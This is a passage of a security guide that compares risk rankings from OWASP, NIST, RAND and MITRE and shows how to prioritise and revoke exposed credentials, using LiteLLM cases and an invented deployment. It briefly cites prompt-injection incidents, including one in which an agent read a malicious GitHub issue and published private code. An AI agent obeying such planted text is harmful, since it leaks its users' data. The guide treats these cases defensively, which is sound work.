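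OWASP compiled the pipeline list from a broader range of sources: a review of hundreds of pipeline environments, discussions with experts and published accounts of incidents. But the list gives no figures for how often each weakness appeared, so readers can't check the ranking. Both of the project's founders worked at Cider Security, a pipeline security company that sponsored the project. The only version dates from 2022.

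Contributors to the first language-model list, in 2023, proposed 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. By the 2025 edition, disclosure of sensitive information had moved up from sixth place to second and supply-chain weaknesses from fifth to third, while model theft no longer had its own entry. The votes can't show whether these changes came from attackers changing their habits or contributors changing their minds.

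OWASP (2025) linked entries in its agent list, published in December 2025, to known incidents. EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, illustrates the top entry, in which hidden instructions change an agent's goal. An incident is good evidence that a risk is real, but one example per entry can't show that the third risk belongs above the fourth. One of the project's leaders works for Tenable, another security company, according to OWASP's release announcement (2025).

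Security companies see more break-ins than almost anyone else, so it makes sense for their staff to write these lists. But the staff also have little incentive to rank a problem low when their employer sells a solution to it.

### Where credentials, pipelines and data stand

*OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, which is entirely about machine credentials, ranks improper offboarding first, meaning the failure to remove identities that nobody needs any more. Leaked secrets come second, vulnerable third-party identities third, weak authentication fourth and excessive privileges fifth. Long-lived secrets are seventh, and people's use of machine accounts is last.

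In the pipeline list, weak approval controls rank first, poor management of identities and access second, and abuse of software dependencies third. "Poisoned pipeline execution", in which an attacker changes the instructions a runner carries out, is fourth. Poor handling of credentials is only sixth.

The language-model list ranks prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, the supply chain, and poisoned data or models. Excessive agency, which includes giving a model's tools more permissions than they need, is sixth. The list has no separate entry for stolen keys. Of the four lists, it gives stored data the most prominent place.

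Identity and privilege abuse is third in the agent list and covers credentials that agents inherit, misuse or leak, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Compromised tools and plugins are fourth. The list covers data mainly in its sixth entry, the poisoning of an agent's memory or search index.

Most of these differences aren't contradictions, since leaked secrets can be both the second most serious of ten identity problems and the sixth most serious of ten pipeline problems. But the lists differ on whether leaks rank above excessive permissions. The machine-identity list ranks leaked secrets three places above excessive privileges, while the pipeline list ranks credential handling four places below access management, a broad entry that includes excessive permissions.

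The pipeline order fits the LiteLLM case from October better, because the owner's token having broad access mattered more than the leak itself. One case can't settle which order is better in general, though. If a company's tokens all have narrow access, leaks may well be the bigger problem.

### One attack under many names

The table matches each failure in that attack to the closest entry in each list, with the entry's rank in brackets. The matches are approximate because the lists categorize the same events differently.

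| What went wrong | Machine identities | Pipelines | Language-model applications | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone published the master key | Secret leakage (2) | Credential hygiene (6) | No close match | Identity and privilege abuse (3) |
| Nobody revoked it | Improper offboarding (1) | Identity and access management (2) | No close match | Identity and privilege abuse (3) |
| The agent platform held an owner's token | Overprivileged identity (5) | Identity and access management (2) | Excessive agency (6) | Identity and privilege abuse (3) |
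| New branch instructions made runners send out secrets | No close match | Poisoned pipeline execution (4) | No close match | No close match |
| One intruder could both start and approve a release | No close match | Flow control (1) | No close match | No close match |
| Users installed the malicious release | Vulnerable third-party identity (3) | Dependency chain abuse (3) | Supply chain (3) | Agentic supply chain (4) |

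The lists use different names for the same problem because they were written for different readers. When a token grants too much access, an identity team sees an account with too many rights, while a developer sees an agent that can do too much. A company that gives each team its own list may therefore count one problem more than once, or find that every team thought another would fix it.

One incident can fit several categories on the same list. OWASP classifies the 2025 GitHub case, in which an agent read a malicious issue and published private code, under the agentic supply chain. It could equally go under goal hijacking, because a stranger's text redirected the agent, or under identity and privilege abuse, because the agent's token was too broad. The last category would be the most useful to whoever has to fix the problem, since the remedy is a narrower token.

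GitGuardian notes that credentials are a recurring factor in the other pipeline risks. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the table supports it. Three of the six failures concern credential handling, and a fourth led to the theft of more credentials.

### NIST's priorities for AI systems

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework describes 106 results that a security programme should achieve, such as "inventories of hardware are maintained". Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, rated each result three times, for three purposes:

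- "Secure" covers protecting AI systems.
- "Defend" covers using AI for security work.
- "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI.

A 1 marks a high-priority result, which an organisation should typically work on immediately if it has the resources. A 2 marks a moderate-priority result, which comes next. A 3 marks a "foundational" result, which is generally important but may be less urgent. Megas and colleagues stress that foundational doesn't mean low priority and that every result deserves consideration.

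These are the draft's "Secure" ratings for the results closest to credentials, pipelines, networks and data.

| Area | 1 (high) | 2 (moderate) | 3 (foundational) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Map of network data flows; inventory of data; management of systems and data throughout their lives | Inventory of software and systems; inventory of suppliers' services; ranking of assets by importance | Inventory of hardware |
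| Supply chain | Supply-chain risk as part of general risk management; monitoring of each supplier's risks | Supply-chain programme; ranking of suppliers; contract terms; checks before signing; suppliers' part in incident plans | Suppliers' roles; monitoring of security practices over a product's life; arrangements after a contract ends |
| Identity and access | Management of identities and credentials; limits on permissions | None | Proof of identity; authentication; protection of identity tokens; physical access |
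| Data | Stored data; data in use | Backups | Data in transit |
| Platform | Configuration; logging | Blocking of unauthorised software; secure development | Software maintenance, including patches; hardware maintenance |
| Network and infrastructure | None | Protection from unauthorised access; resilience; capacity | Protection from environmental threats |

Of these 37 results, 11 are ranked 1, 14 are ranked 2 and 12 are ranked 3. Credential management is ranked 1 because AI systems may need their own identities so that an organisation can trace what each system did. Limits on permissions are ranked 1 because AI systems can interact in ways that are hard to predict. Data in use is ranked 1 partly because a search by meaning, which looks for related text, is harder to confine than an ordinary database query, which returns exactly the fields it names.

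#### What "foundational" hides

A LiteLLM gateway with the default master key or the unpatched database flaw was open to anyone who could connect to it. Reading the 3s as "do this later" would mean putting off the authentication and patching that prevent this. Megas and colleagues assume that an organisation already has a working security programme, so a 3 can mean that AI adds little to what the organisation should be doing anyway. That assumption is probably wrong for a company that set up its gateway last month without a security review.

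The ratings don't consistently measure what is new about AI, either. Monitoring suppliers' risks gets a 1 even though the draft describes the methods as largely unchanged. Deciding who is accountable for an autonomous system's actions gets a 3, although the question rarely came up in security programmes before agents. The ratings therefore mix how important a result is with how much AI changes it, and a reader can't work out either from the number alone.

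Reading only the "Secure" column is also risky. Patching gets a 3 there but a 1 under "Thwart", because AI helps attackers find and use old flaws. Protecting networks from unauthorised access gets a 2 under "Secure" and a 1 under "Thwart" for a similar reason. An organisation that runs an AI gateway also has to resist attackers who use AI, so it should probably follow the more urgent of the two ratings.

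The instruction to list AI models, keys, agents and their permissions is also in an unexpected column. It appears under "Defend", as part of the software inventory. Under "Secure", the same result has only a comment that standard practices apply and that embedded AI can be hard to spot. A team protecting an ordinary customer-service agent needs the fuller instruction as much as a team using AI for its own defence.

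#### The profile's present status

Megas and colleagues published the draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. By April, NIST had received more than 1,400 comments and wanted to drop the ratings altogether. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) sets out four options:

1. Keep three levels and define them better.
2. Add a fourth level for work that has to come first.
3. Replace the priorities with a measure of how much AI changes each result.
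4. Remove the ratings and keep the explanations, which is NIST's preference.

The preference goes further than the main complaints from commenters, who, in NIST's summary, asked for clearer terms, an extra level or an explanation of how the ratings were decided. NIST's reasons are mostly practical. Priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, and they change quickly as AI does. An organisation that also follows a NIST profile for its own industry might face two conflicting sets of ratings. A "foundational" label could also make it harder for a security team to get money for something critical, because whoever controls the budget may read it as the lowest of three grades.

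NIST (2026) held a working session on these options and polled participants live. NIST had planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026, but in November the project's status was still "Reviewing Comments". NIST has also renamed the project, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", almost everywhere that NIST used to write "AI", although the December draft keeps its old title. The subject is the same and still includes ordinary tools that generate text and images. Anyone citing the ratings should give the draft's date and mention that NIST may remove them.

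### RAND's levels for model weights

A company that trains its own model has to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which most gateway operators don't have. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

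| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

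These levels are cumulative, unlike the ranks in an OWASP list. An organisation with some protections against state attackers still needs the protections against amateurs.

The rules for credentials and networks get stricter as the attacker gets stronger. Standard practices, such as multi-factor login and prompt patching, protect against much of what the weakest attackers try. Against stronger ones, Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing how many people can access them, and hardening the interfaces through which software uses the model. They also recommend a programme for detecting malicious insiders, who have valid credentials. Stopping the most capable states would probably require fully isolated networks, specialised hardware and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

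Measures that protect a model's weights, such as limits on outgoing data, don't automatically protect everything else. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the network's outgoing link carries at most one gigabyte a day. Copying the weights would take 1,000 days, but a 100-character provider key would get through in about a hundredth of a second.

A developer could therefore guard its weights very well and still leak its customers' prompts through a misconfigured log. If an organisation calls an outside provider's model or runs one whose weights anyone can download, the levels mainly help it decide which attackers it expects to stop. The person who found LiteLLM's key could get in with a small fraction of the budget listed in the table.

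### MITRE ATLAS and its use on pipelines

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal, such as getting in, obtaining credentials or taking data out. It also describes defences and real cases, including the exposed Clearview AI credentials, but it doesn't rank any of its entries.

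An unranked catalogue is still useful for finding gaps. Patel and colleagues, whose survey of machine-learning pipelines supplied the Clearview example, matched ATLAS techniques to the stages of a pipeline. They started with the information that attackers gather before an attack, and they included the defences against the techniques at each stage. A team can do the same with its own pipeline, marking which defence covers each technique at each stage. Someone then needs to explain any blanks, which may only mean that the team doesn't have the system that a technique targets.

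The number of techniques ATLAS lists at a stage is a poor guide to the danger there. ATLAS contains only what researchers and victims have made public, so a well-studied attack on training data may have several entries while a common password mistake has one. Dividing a security budget in proportion to the entries would therefore favor the attacks that interest researchers.

### NIST's overlays and which documents are binding

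The Cyber AI Profile describes results, and NIST's control overlays are meant to describe how to achieve them. A control is a specific safeguard, such as giving each account only the permissions it needs. NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, contains hundreds of controls, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to one situation. When the draft profile appeared, NIST was developing overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents.

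Megas and colleagues list 12 controls from SP 800-53 for the outcome about limiting permissions, most of which predate AI agents. An engineer still has to work out what "least privilege" means for a program that chooses its own next step. A good overlay would define this, perhaps by requiring a separate token for each task.

Few organisations have to follow these frameworks. US federal agencies must select controls from SP 800-53 for their own information systems, and an overlay is binding on an agency's systems once the agency adopts it. The Cybersecurity Framework and its profiles are voluntary for private companies. OWASP, RAND and MITRE cannot require anyone to follow their guidance.

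Companies can be held to these documents even though they are voluntary. KPMG (2026) expects that regulators may use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. Customers can also write any of the documents into a contract. Contracts should name specific measures, such as revoking leaked keys within an hour, because "compliance with the OWASP Top 10" has no agreed test.

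### Opinion, age and a common starting point

These rankings rest at least partly on opinion. Megas and colleagues call their own rating process "a subjective exercise". The frameworks also borrow from each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Megas and colleagues cite OWASP's supply-chain entry beside dozens of results, including one about whether an organisation understands its mission. Their draft also cites MITRE's catalogue throughout, and seven of the draft's nine authors were at MITRE. Three frameworks put the supply chain near the top, but two of those rankings may be based on the third.

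The categories in security rankings seem to last longer than the order. NIST wanted to remove its ratings less than five months after publishing them. But OWASP's 2022 pipeline list still describes the attacks of 2026 quite well. Its fourth entry covers what the wfx attacker did to thousands of repositories, and its first covers LiteLLM's relaxed approval rule. The list lacks newer technology, such as agents that read strangers' text on a runner.

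The Cloud Security Alliance's *We Are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security* objects more fundamentally that organisations keep governing machine identities with models designed for human users. This is a fair criticism for agents, since removing unused accounts and shortening token lifetimes doesn't stop prompt injection. But most of the failures at LiteLLM were old-fashioned ones that the existing lists describe well.

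The best defence of the lists is that they give people a starting point and a common vocabulary, neither of which depends on the exact ranking. A small company with no security staff is better off working through ten imperfect entries than all 106 of NIST's results in no order. A buyer and a supplier can also discuss "secret leakage" without first having to agree on what it means.

The published order can mislead a team that uses it to choose between two actual problems. Suppose the team finds a leaked key that can only read a public dataset, and an agent holding an unleaked token with owner's rights over all the company's code. OWASP's machine-identity list ranks secret leakage second and excessive privilege fifth, but the team should still replace the agent's token first.

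## Scoring the findings and deciding what to fix first

Security frameworks rank categories of weakness, but a team has to rank specific findings, such as an old key and an unpatched server. Four public tools grade individual software flaws.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System | How an attacker gets to the flaw, how hard it is to use, what access it requires and what damage it allows | A severity score from 0 to 10 |
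| EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System | The product's maker, the flaw's age and description, published attack code, online mentions, observed attacks | The estimated chance that someone exploits the flaw within 30 days |
| CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | Evidence of real attacks | Listed or not listed |
| SSVC, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization | Answers to a few questions about the flaw and the organisation | A recommended action |

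### How each tool works

CVSS scores come from a formula. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the version 3 equations. These apply to a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)), where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability
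- Score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

The worst value for every input gives 3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Any flaw that a stranger can easily use over a network to take full control therefore scores 9.8, unless the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. In that case a different formula applies, and a flaw that requires an ordinary account can score 9.9, so it can outrank one that anybody on the internet can use.

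EPSS estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited, but not how much damage that would cause. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, publishes new scores every day. Version 5, released on 15 June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new model scores 0.633 at ranking exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. Empirical Security helped create EPSS and sells support for it, so these results are the developers' own evaluation.

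To compare an EPSS score with a yearly risk, Hellsten and colleagues use 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30), where p is the 30-day probability. A score of 3.5% becomes about 35% a year. The formula assumes that p stays constant, but it often changes. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-68613, whose EPSS score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% three weeks later. CISA added it to the catalogue the following March.

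CISA set up its catalogue of exploited flaws in 2021 under the directive *BOD 22-01*. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but an unlisted flaw may be dangerous too, because CISA can list only flaws that it learns have been used in attacks.

SSVC, which Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2019, produces a decision instead of a number. In Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, the authors describe CISA's version, which asks four questions:

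1. Has anyone exploited the flaw, or published a way to do so?
2. Can an attacker automate the attack?
3. Does the attacker get partial or total control?
4. How badly would an attack affect the organisation's mission and the public's well-being?

The answers lead to "Track", "Track*", "Attend" or "Act", where "Act" means fixing the flaw as soon as possible. CISA doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer, so its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption.

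On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 directive with *BOD 26-04* (2026), which is informed by SSVC. The new directive sets deadlines for US civilian agencies according to four facts: whether the vulnerable system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the attack can be automated and whether it gives attackers total control. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells vulnerability scanners, explains that each of the 16 combinations requires a fix within 3, 14 or 60 days, or at the next upgrade. For a catalogued flaw that gives total control, the agency has three days and must also check whether an attacker has already got in. Agencies have until 7 December to meet the new deadlines.

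The directive would probably have given agencies three days to fix LiteLLM's MCP preview flaw, because the flaw lets attackers run any command on the machine. CISA listed the flaw two days before issuing the directive and gave agencies two weeks. The flaw's CVSS score is 8.7, below the "critical" band that starts at 9 (The Hacker News, 2026).

CISA found that only 1% of the flaws on one large agency's systems needed a fix within three days, while over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Agencies have to decide for themselves which systems are exposed. A former CISA section chief, now at the security company runZero, asks whether a system behind a firewall still counts as internal when someone finds a serious flaw in the firewall.

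### How well the scores predict attacks

Martinuz and Ceravolo tested CVSS and EPSS as a busy team might use them, by selecting only the top 5% of flaws under each system. They used 38,368 flaws published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and reconstructed the scores each had 30 days after publication. Of the 40 flaws that CISA listed over the next 180 days, 5 were in the CVSS selection and 16 were in the EPSS selection. A random selection would have included about two, so CVSS severity scores carry some information, but 21 of the 40 flaws were in neither selection.

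CVSS did poorly partly because so many flaws share a score. The list had 1,919 places, and 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for the last 1,678 of them. The researchers broke ties by publication date, so a rule unrelated to risk filled 87% of the list. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only 9.

EPSS lost its advantage in early 2026, when it caught 3 of 11 flaws and CVSS caught 4. A different tie-breaking rule could have given CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5, so this smaller sample doesn't show which is better. The results also depend on who assigned the severity scores. Most came from software makers and other outside providers, and without those scores, CVSS caught 1 flaw in 2025 and none in 2026.

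The test also leaves out flaws that CISA had listed before day 30. There were 92 of these in 2025, more than twice the 40 listed later. A team should therefore check the catalogue before looking at any score, and keep checking it.

EPSS is more useful for ranking flaws than for predicting that a particular one will be attacked. Koscinski and colleagues, who compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws, seem to contradict the good result for EPSS. They also looked at flaws in CISA's catalogue and found that fewer than 20% had ever scored above 50% on EPSS before CISA listed them. But 50% is a very high threshold when only about one flaw in a thousand in Martinuz and Ceravolo's sample later reached the catalogue. A flaw with a 10% score would still deserve attention.

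Severity scores describe the possible damage, which EPSS leaves out, but they make a poor patching rule by themselves. According to Empirical Security, fixing every flaw with a score of 7 or more could mean fixing over half of all published flaws.

### Findings that have no CVE

CVE numbers are for flaws that many organisations may share. The master key that LiteLLM leaked in May opened only LiteLLM's own agent platform, so nobody had a reason to give it one. Without a CVE number, a key has no published severity score or EPSS score, and CISA can't add it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The same is true of an over-broad token or a pipeline step with a movable tag. A team that sorts its findings by score may see these at the bottom of the list or not at all.

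Some ordinary software flaws are also missing from the official vulnerability list. On 5 October, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 public CVE numbers that had no record there, so tools that rely on the list couldn't detect them.

SSVC can still handle a leaked key, because people can answer its questions without a CVE number. CISA publishes most of the answers for known flaws, but for a key the team has to supply them all. If the master key for an internet-facing agent platform leaks, the answers are that the platform is exposed, an attacker can automate the login, and the key gives total control. Tenable sets a three-day deadline for a flaw with those answers, even if it isn't in the catalogue. Three days is too long for a key that a thief may test within seconds, but the deadline does put the finding near the top of the list.

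### OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

A flaw can do more damage in software that an agent controls. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to measure the difference. It starts with a CVSS version 4 score and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do.

OWASP lists ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools, lasting memory and the ability to change its own code. An assessor gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. The calculation is then:

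- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 affects a tool used by an agent whose factors add up to 6, and a demonstration exists. The uplift is 4 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.3, so the score rises to 8.3. Strong protections would lower the score to 5.6. OWASP advises that when most of a score comes from the uplift, the team should restrict the agent instead of focusing on the patch. This advice makes the most sense for problems such as prompt injection, which have no complete patch.

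The formula has some odd effects. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.9 can gain at most 0.1, however powerful the agent is. With strong protections, no flaw can score more than 6.7, which is "medium", so an assessor's opinion of the protections can outweigh everything else. All ten factors count equally, so taking instructions in ordinary language adds as much to the score as being able to rewrite code. OWASP warns users against averaging the scores or treating small differences as meaningful, which is sensible because the inputs are rough.

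The AIVSS project is still at an early stage. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced the current version in March, and OWASP calls the 0.67 figure provisional until organisations report how well their protections work. In the AIVSS document, the project's experts rank manipulation of an agent's goals as the least severe of ten risks, while another OWASP group's top ten for agents ranks it first.

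AIVSS doesn't solve the leaked-key problem, because an assessor would first have to invent a CVSS score for the key. A version based on SSVC might solve it. CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, a draft from Carnegie Mellon's centre for coordinating the handling of software flaws, sets priorities by exploitation, the agent's autonomy and the importance of the systems it can affect. Of the 27 possible combinations, 19 call for action ahead of the normal schedule and only one allows the team to defer. The draft's introduction is still a placeholder. For now, the ten factors in the CVSS-based version are more useful as a checklist for restricting agents than as a way to set deadlines.

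### Six findings in four orders

Suppose a review of the invented deployment, where a leaked master key reached seven systems, turns up six problems:

- **Master key:** a working key to the agent platform is still in the code repository's deleted history.
- **Internal gateway flaw:** anyone with an ordinary account on the company network can become the gateway's administrator and run code. It scores 9.9, as Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* reports for the three LiteLLM flaws used together.
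- **Public gateway flaw:** anyone on the internet can read the gateway's database, and CISA has listed the flaw. It scores 9.3, the figure that Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, gives for LiteLLM's database flaw.
- **Movable tags:** the pipeline uses other people's steps without pinning them to exact versions.
- **Headers in traces:** the monitoring system records the keys that applications use to call the gateway.
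- **Capped key:** a forgotten model provider key still works, but the provider cuts off spending at $500.

The table gives each finding's value under four methods, with its rank in brackets. Each NIST rating is the draft profile's "Secure" rating for the result closest to the finding, and choosing the closest result is a matter of judgement.

| Finding | CVSS score | In CISA's catalogue | NIST rating | Systems reached |
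|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master key | None | Not eligible | 1 (joint first) | 7 (first) |
| Internal gateway flaw | 9.9 (first) | No | 3 (joint last) | 2 (joint third) |
| Public gateway flaw | 9.3 (second) | Yes (first) | 3 (joint last) | 2 (joint third) |
| Movable tags | None | Not eligible | 2 (fourth) | 5 (second) |
| Headers in traces | None | Not eligible | 1 (joint first) | 2 (joint third) |
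| Capped key | None | Not eligible | 1 (joint first) | 0 (last) |

Ranking by severity puts the internal gateway flaw first, although an attacker would need an account and network access to exploit it. Using the catalogue puts the public flaw first, which is the better choice because attackers are already exploiting it. Neither method ranks the other four findings.

The NIST ratings nearly reverse the severity order. Patching gets a 3, while credential management gets a 1 whether the credential is the master key or a forgotten key that could cost $500. If patching were given the more urgent "Thwart" rating instead, at least five of the six findings would be tied at the top.

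Reach separates the two credentials clearly, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and it depends on the accuracy of the graph. The two gateway flaws reach only the gateway and the traces because, in this deployment, the platform's coding agents call their model provider directly. If those agents used the gateway, an attacker who controlled it could send them instructions, and both flaws might reach all seven systems.

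### Expected loss avoided per hour

A team can combine likelihood, damage and effort in one estimate:

Loss avoided per hour = drop in yearly probability × loss ÷ hours of work

The drop is the chance of an attack in a year before the fix minus the chance after it. All the inputs in this table are invented. The last two columns show the result if the drop, the loss and the hours are each wrong by a factor of two and all three errors push the result the same way, which changes it by a factor of eight.

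| Finding | Drop in yearly probability | Loss | Hours | Loss avoided per hour | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master key | 30 points | $2,000,000 | 2 | $300,000 | $37,500 | $2,400,000 |
| Public gateway flaw | 40 points | $600,000 | 8 | $30,000 | $3,750 | $240,000 |
| Movable tags | 4 points | $1,500,000 | 20 | $3,000 | $375 | $24,000 |
| Internal gateway flaw | 3 points | $600,000 | 8 | $2,250 | $281 | $18,000 |
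| Headers in traces | 10 points | $200,000 | 10 | $2,000 | $250 | $16,000 |
| Capped key | 10 points | $500 | 0.5 | $100 | $12.50 | $800 |

The master key ranks ahead of the last four findings under any combination of these errors, because its lowest value is higher than their highest. It also stays ahead of the public gateway flaw if only one of the two estimates is wrong. The order can change if both are badly wrong in opposite directions, but this hardly matters because the two fixes take ten hours in total. The team should start both at once if it has enough people.

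The public flaw stays ahead of the three findings below it unless the estimates on both sides of the comparison are wrong. The order of those three is much less certain. Doubling the estimated hours for the movable tags would move them from third place to fifth. The team can choose among the three by convenience or spend an hour improving the estimates, but it shouldn't debate a difference as small as $3,000 versus $2,250.

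The capped key comes last unless several estimates are wrong. At $100 an hour, the staff time needed to delete it may cost more than the deletion saves, though the team may still want one fewer key to track.

The calculation should compare fixes instead of findings, since one fix may solve two problems. If the invented team upgrades straight to a version that fixes both gateway flaws, as LiteLLM's 1.83.14 did, and this adds one hour of testing, the internal flaw takes one hour to fix instead of eight. The value of fixing it rises from $2,250 to $18,000 an hour, which moves it up to third place.

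### Why the values can't be added

Two findings may be steps in the same attack. Someone who reads the traces can take an application's key and use it to get the ordinary account access needed to exploit the internal gateway flaw. Suppose this route accounts for two of that flaw's three percentage points, or an expected loss of $12,000 a year. The team can block it by either cleaning up the traces or upgrading the gateway, so the table includes the full $12,000 in the value of each fix. The two fixes' yearly values, $20,000 and $18,000, add up to $38,000, but doing both avoids only $26,000 in expected losses.

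Adding up the benefits of separate fixes can also understate their combined benefit. Suppose two independent routes lead to the customer database, and each gives attackers a 50% chance of reaching it in a year. The chance that at least one works is 75%. Closing either route alone lowers that chance by 25 points, to 50%, but closing both lowers it by 75 points, to zero. A team that evaluated each fix separately and added the results would expect a drop of only 50 points.

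#### Cutting a shared link

An attacker could reach the runner through either the master key or the movable tags, then use the runner's cloud role to reach the production cluster, the database, the gateway and the traces. The team could narrow that role so that the runner can deliver new software but can't read the cluster's secrets. A person would also have to approve each release, because malicious software could read those secrets once it was running in the cluster. With both changes, an attacker with the master key could reach three systems instead of seven, and one who controlled a pipeline step could reach only the runner. Patching the internal gateway flaw alone would leave those totals at seven and five.

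Suppose the team has already revoked the master key. The movable tags still give attackers a 4% chance a year of controlling the runner, and the team guesses that there is a 10% chance of someone getting there another way, such as through a different leaked key. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.96 × 0.90) = 13.6%. If $1.4 million of the possible loss lies beyond the runner and the changes take 24 hours, they avoid about $7,900 of expected loss per hour of work, three and a half times as much as patching the 9.9 flaw as a separate job. Even if the changes stopped only half the attacks, they would avoid about $4,000 an hour, which is still more than the patch.

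No finding on the review's list led to this fix, because the runner's role worked as designed and had no score. The runner is the kind of "bridging node" that Hellsten and colleagues describe in their comparison of four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network attacked in 2015. They note that attackers' movement through such nodes often matters more in industrial networks than the severity of any single flaw.

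Each fix changes the value of those that remain. Once the runner can't open the cluster, pinning the movable tags prevents only the $100,000 of possible loss at the runner itself, so the value of pinning them falls from $3,000 an hour to $200. The team should recalculate these values after every major fix, starting with the findings that share a path with it.

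## Revoking an exposed credential and checking for misuse

If outsiders may have seen a key, its owner should revoke it without waiting for the team to rank its priority, because a thief can try it while the team is still estimating the possible loss. The owner should then check whether anyone has misused it.

### How quickly thieves try stolen keys

In two experiments described earlier, hrbrmstr planted keys on decoy servers and Dragos planted them in prompts to AI services. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) traced misuse of two companies' real keys to a break-in at a supplier. They also list twelve AI developer platforms (services on which customers build and run AI software) that disclosed security incidents between 6 October and 3 November.

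| Where the thief got the keys | First known attempt to use them |
|---|---|
| hrbrmstr's decoy servers | Within 10 seconds of the theft |
| A supplier's platform, October 2026 | Within 30 minutes of the reported theft |
| Machines that installed LiteLLM's October release | About 4.5 hours after the upload |
| Dragos's prompts at a hosting provider | Within hours, for some of the keys |
| Machines that installed LiteLLM's March releases | Within as little as 24 hours |

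The delays are measured from different starting points. The 4.5 hours are counted from the upload of the malicious package, but each victim lost its keys later, so the real delay was shorter. The cases also include only attempts that someone noticed, so they can't show how many stolen keys are never tried. None of the delays is for a key published in a code repository. The known attacker first used LiteLLM's master key 136 days after the company published it, so a first week with no observed misuse doesn't show that a key is safe.

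### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian retests secrets that worked when it first found them on public GitHub. Of those found in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. Its figures for newer leaks are higher, at 66% for secrets found in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

Owners who revoke exposed secrets seem to do so early. About 23% of the 2025 secrets had stopped working by the retest, a year or less after discovery, while the share of 2022 secrets still working fell by only about six percentage points during 2025. At that pace, half of the surviving 2022 secrets would still work more than seven years from now. The comparison is rough because the groups contain different kinds of keys. Harmless test keys explain only a little of the persistence, since GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets are low-impact by nature.

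The company says many teams do nothing about an exposed key because they fear that revoking it will cause outages, since the key may have been copied into build systems, container images and suppliers' settings. Warnings don't help much. GitGuardian and Google sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations about leaked private keys for websites, and fewer than 10% replied. The certificate authorities eventually revoked the certificates that used those keys.

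### Why deleting the key or issuing a new one isn't enough

Deleting a file or rewriting a repository's history, as LiteLLM did in May, hides the key, but the issuer still accepts it. About 18% of the exposed Docker registries that GitGuardian discovered were closed to the public a few weeks later, but several credentials from the closed registries still worked.

An exposed key keeps working until someone revokes it, even after the team installs a new one. A thief with a copy still has access, but the team may think the system is safe because the application runs normally and the dashboard shows a recent replacement date.

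Revoking a key may not end a thief's access, because other keys or temporary tokens the thief obtained with it often still work. If the exposed key is a LiteLLM gateway's master key, and LiteLLM derived its encryption key from it, a thief with an old copy of the database can still use the revoked key to decrypt the provider keys stored there. The team therefore has to replace the provider keys too, and plan how the gateway will re-encrypt its stored keys under the new master key.

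### The first hour, day and week

| When | Step | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
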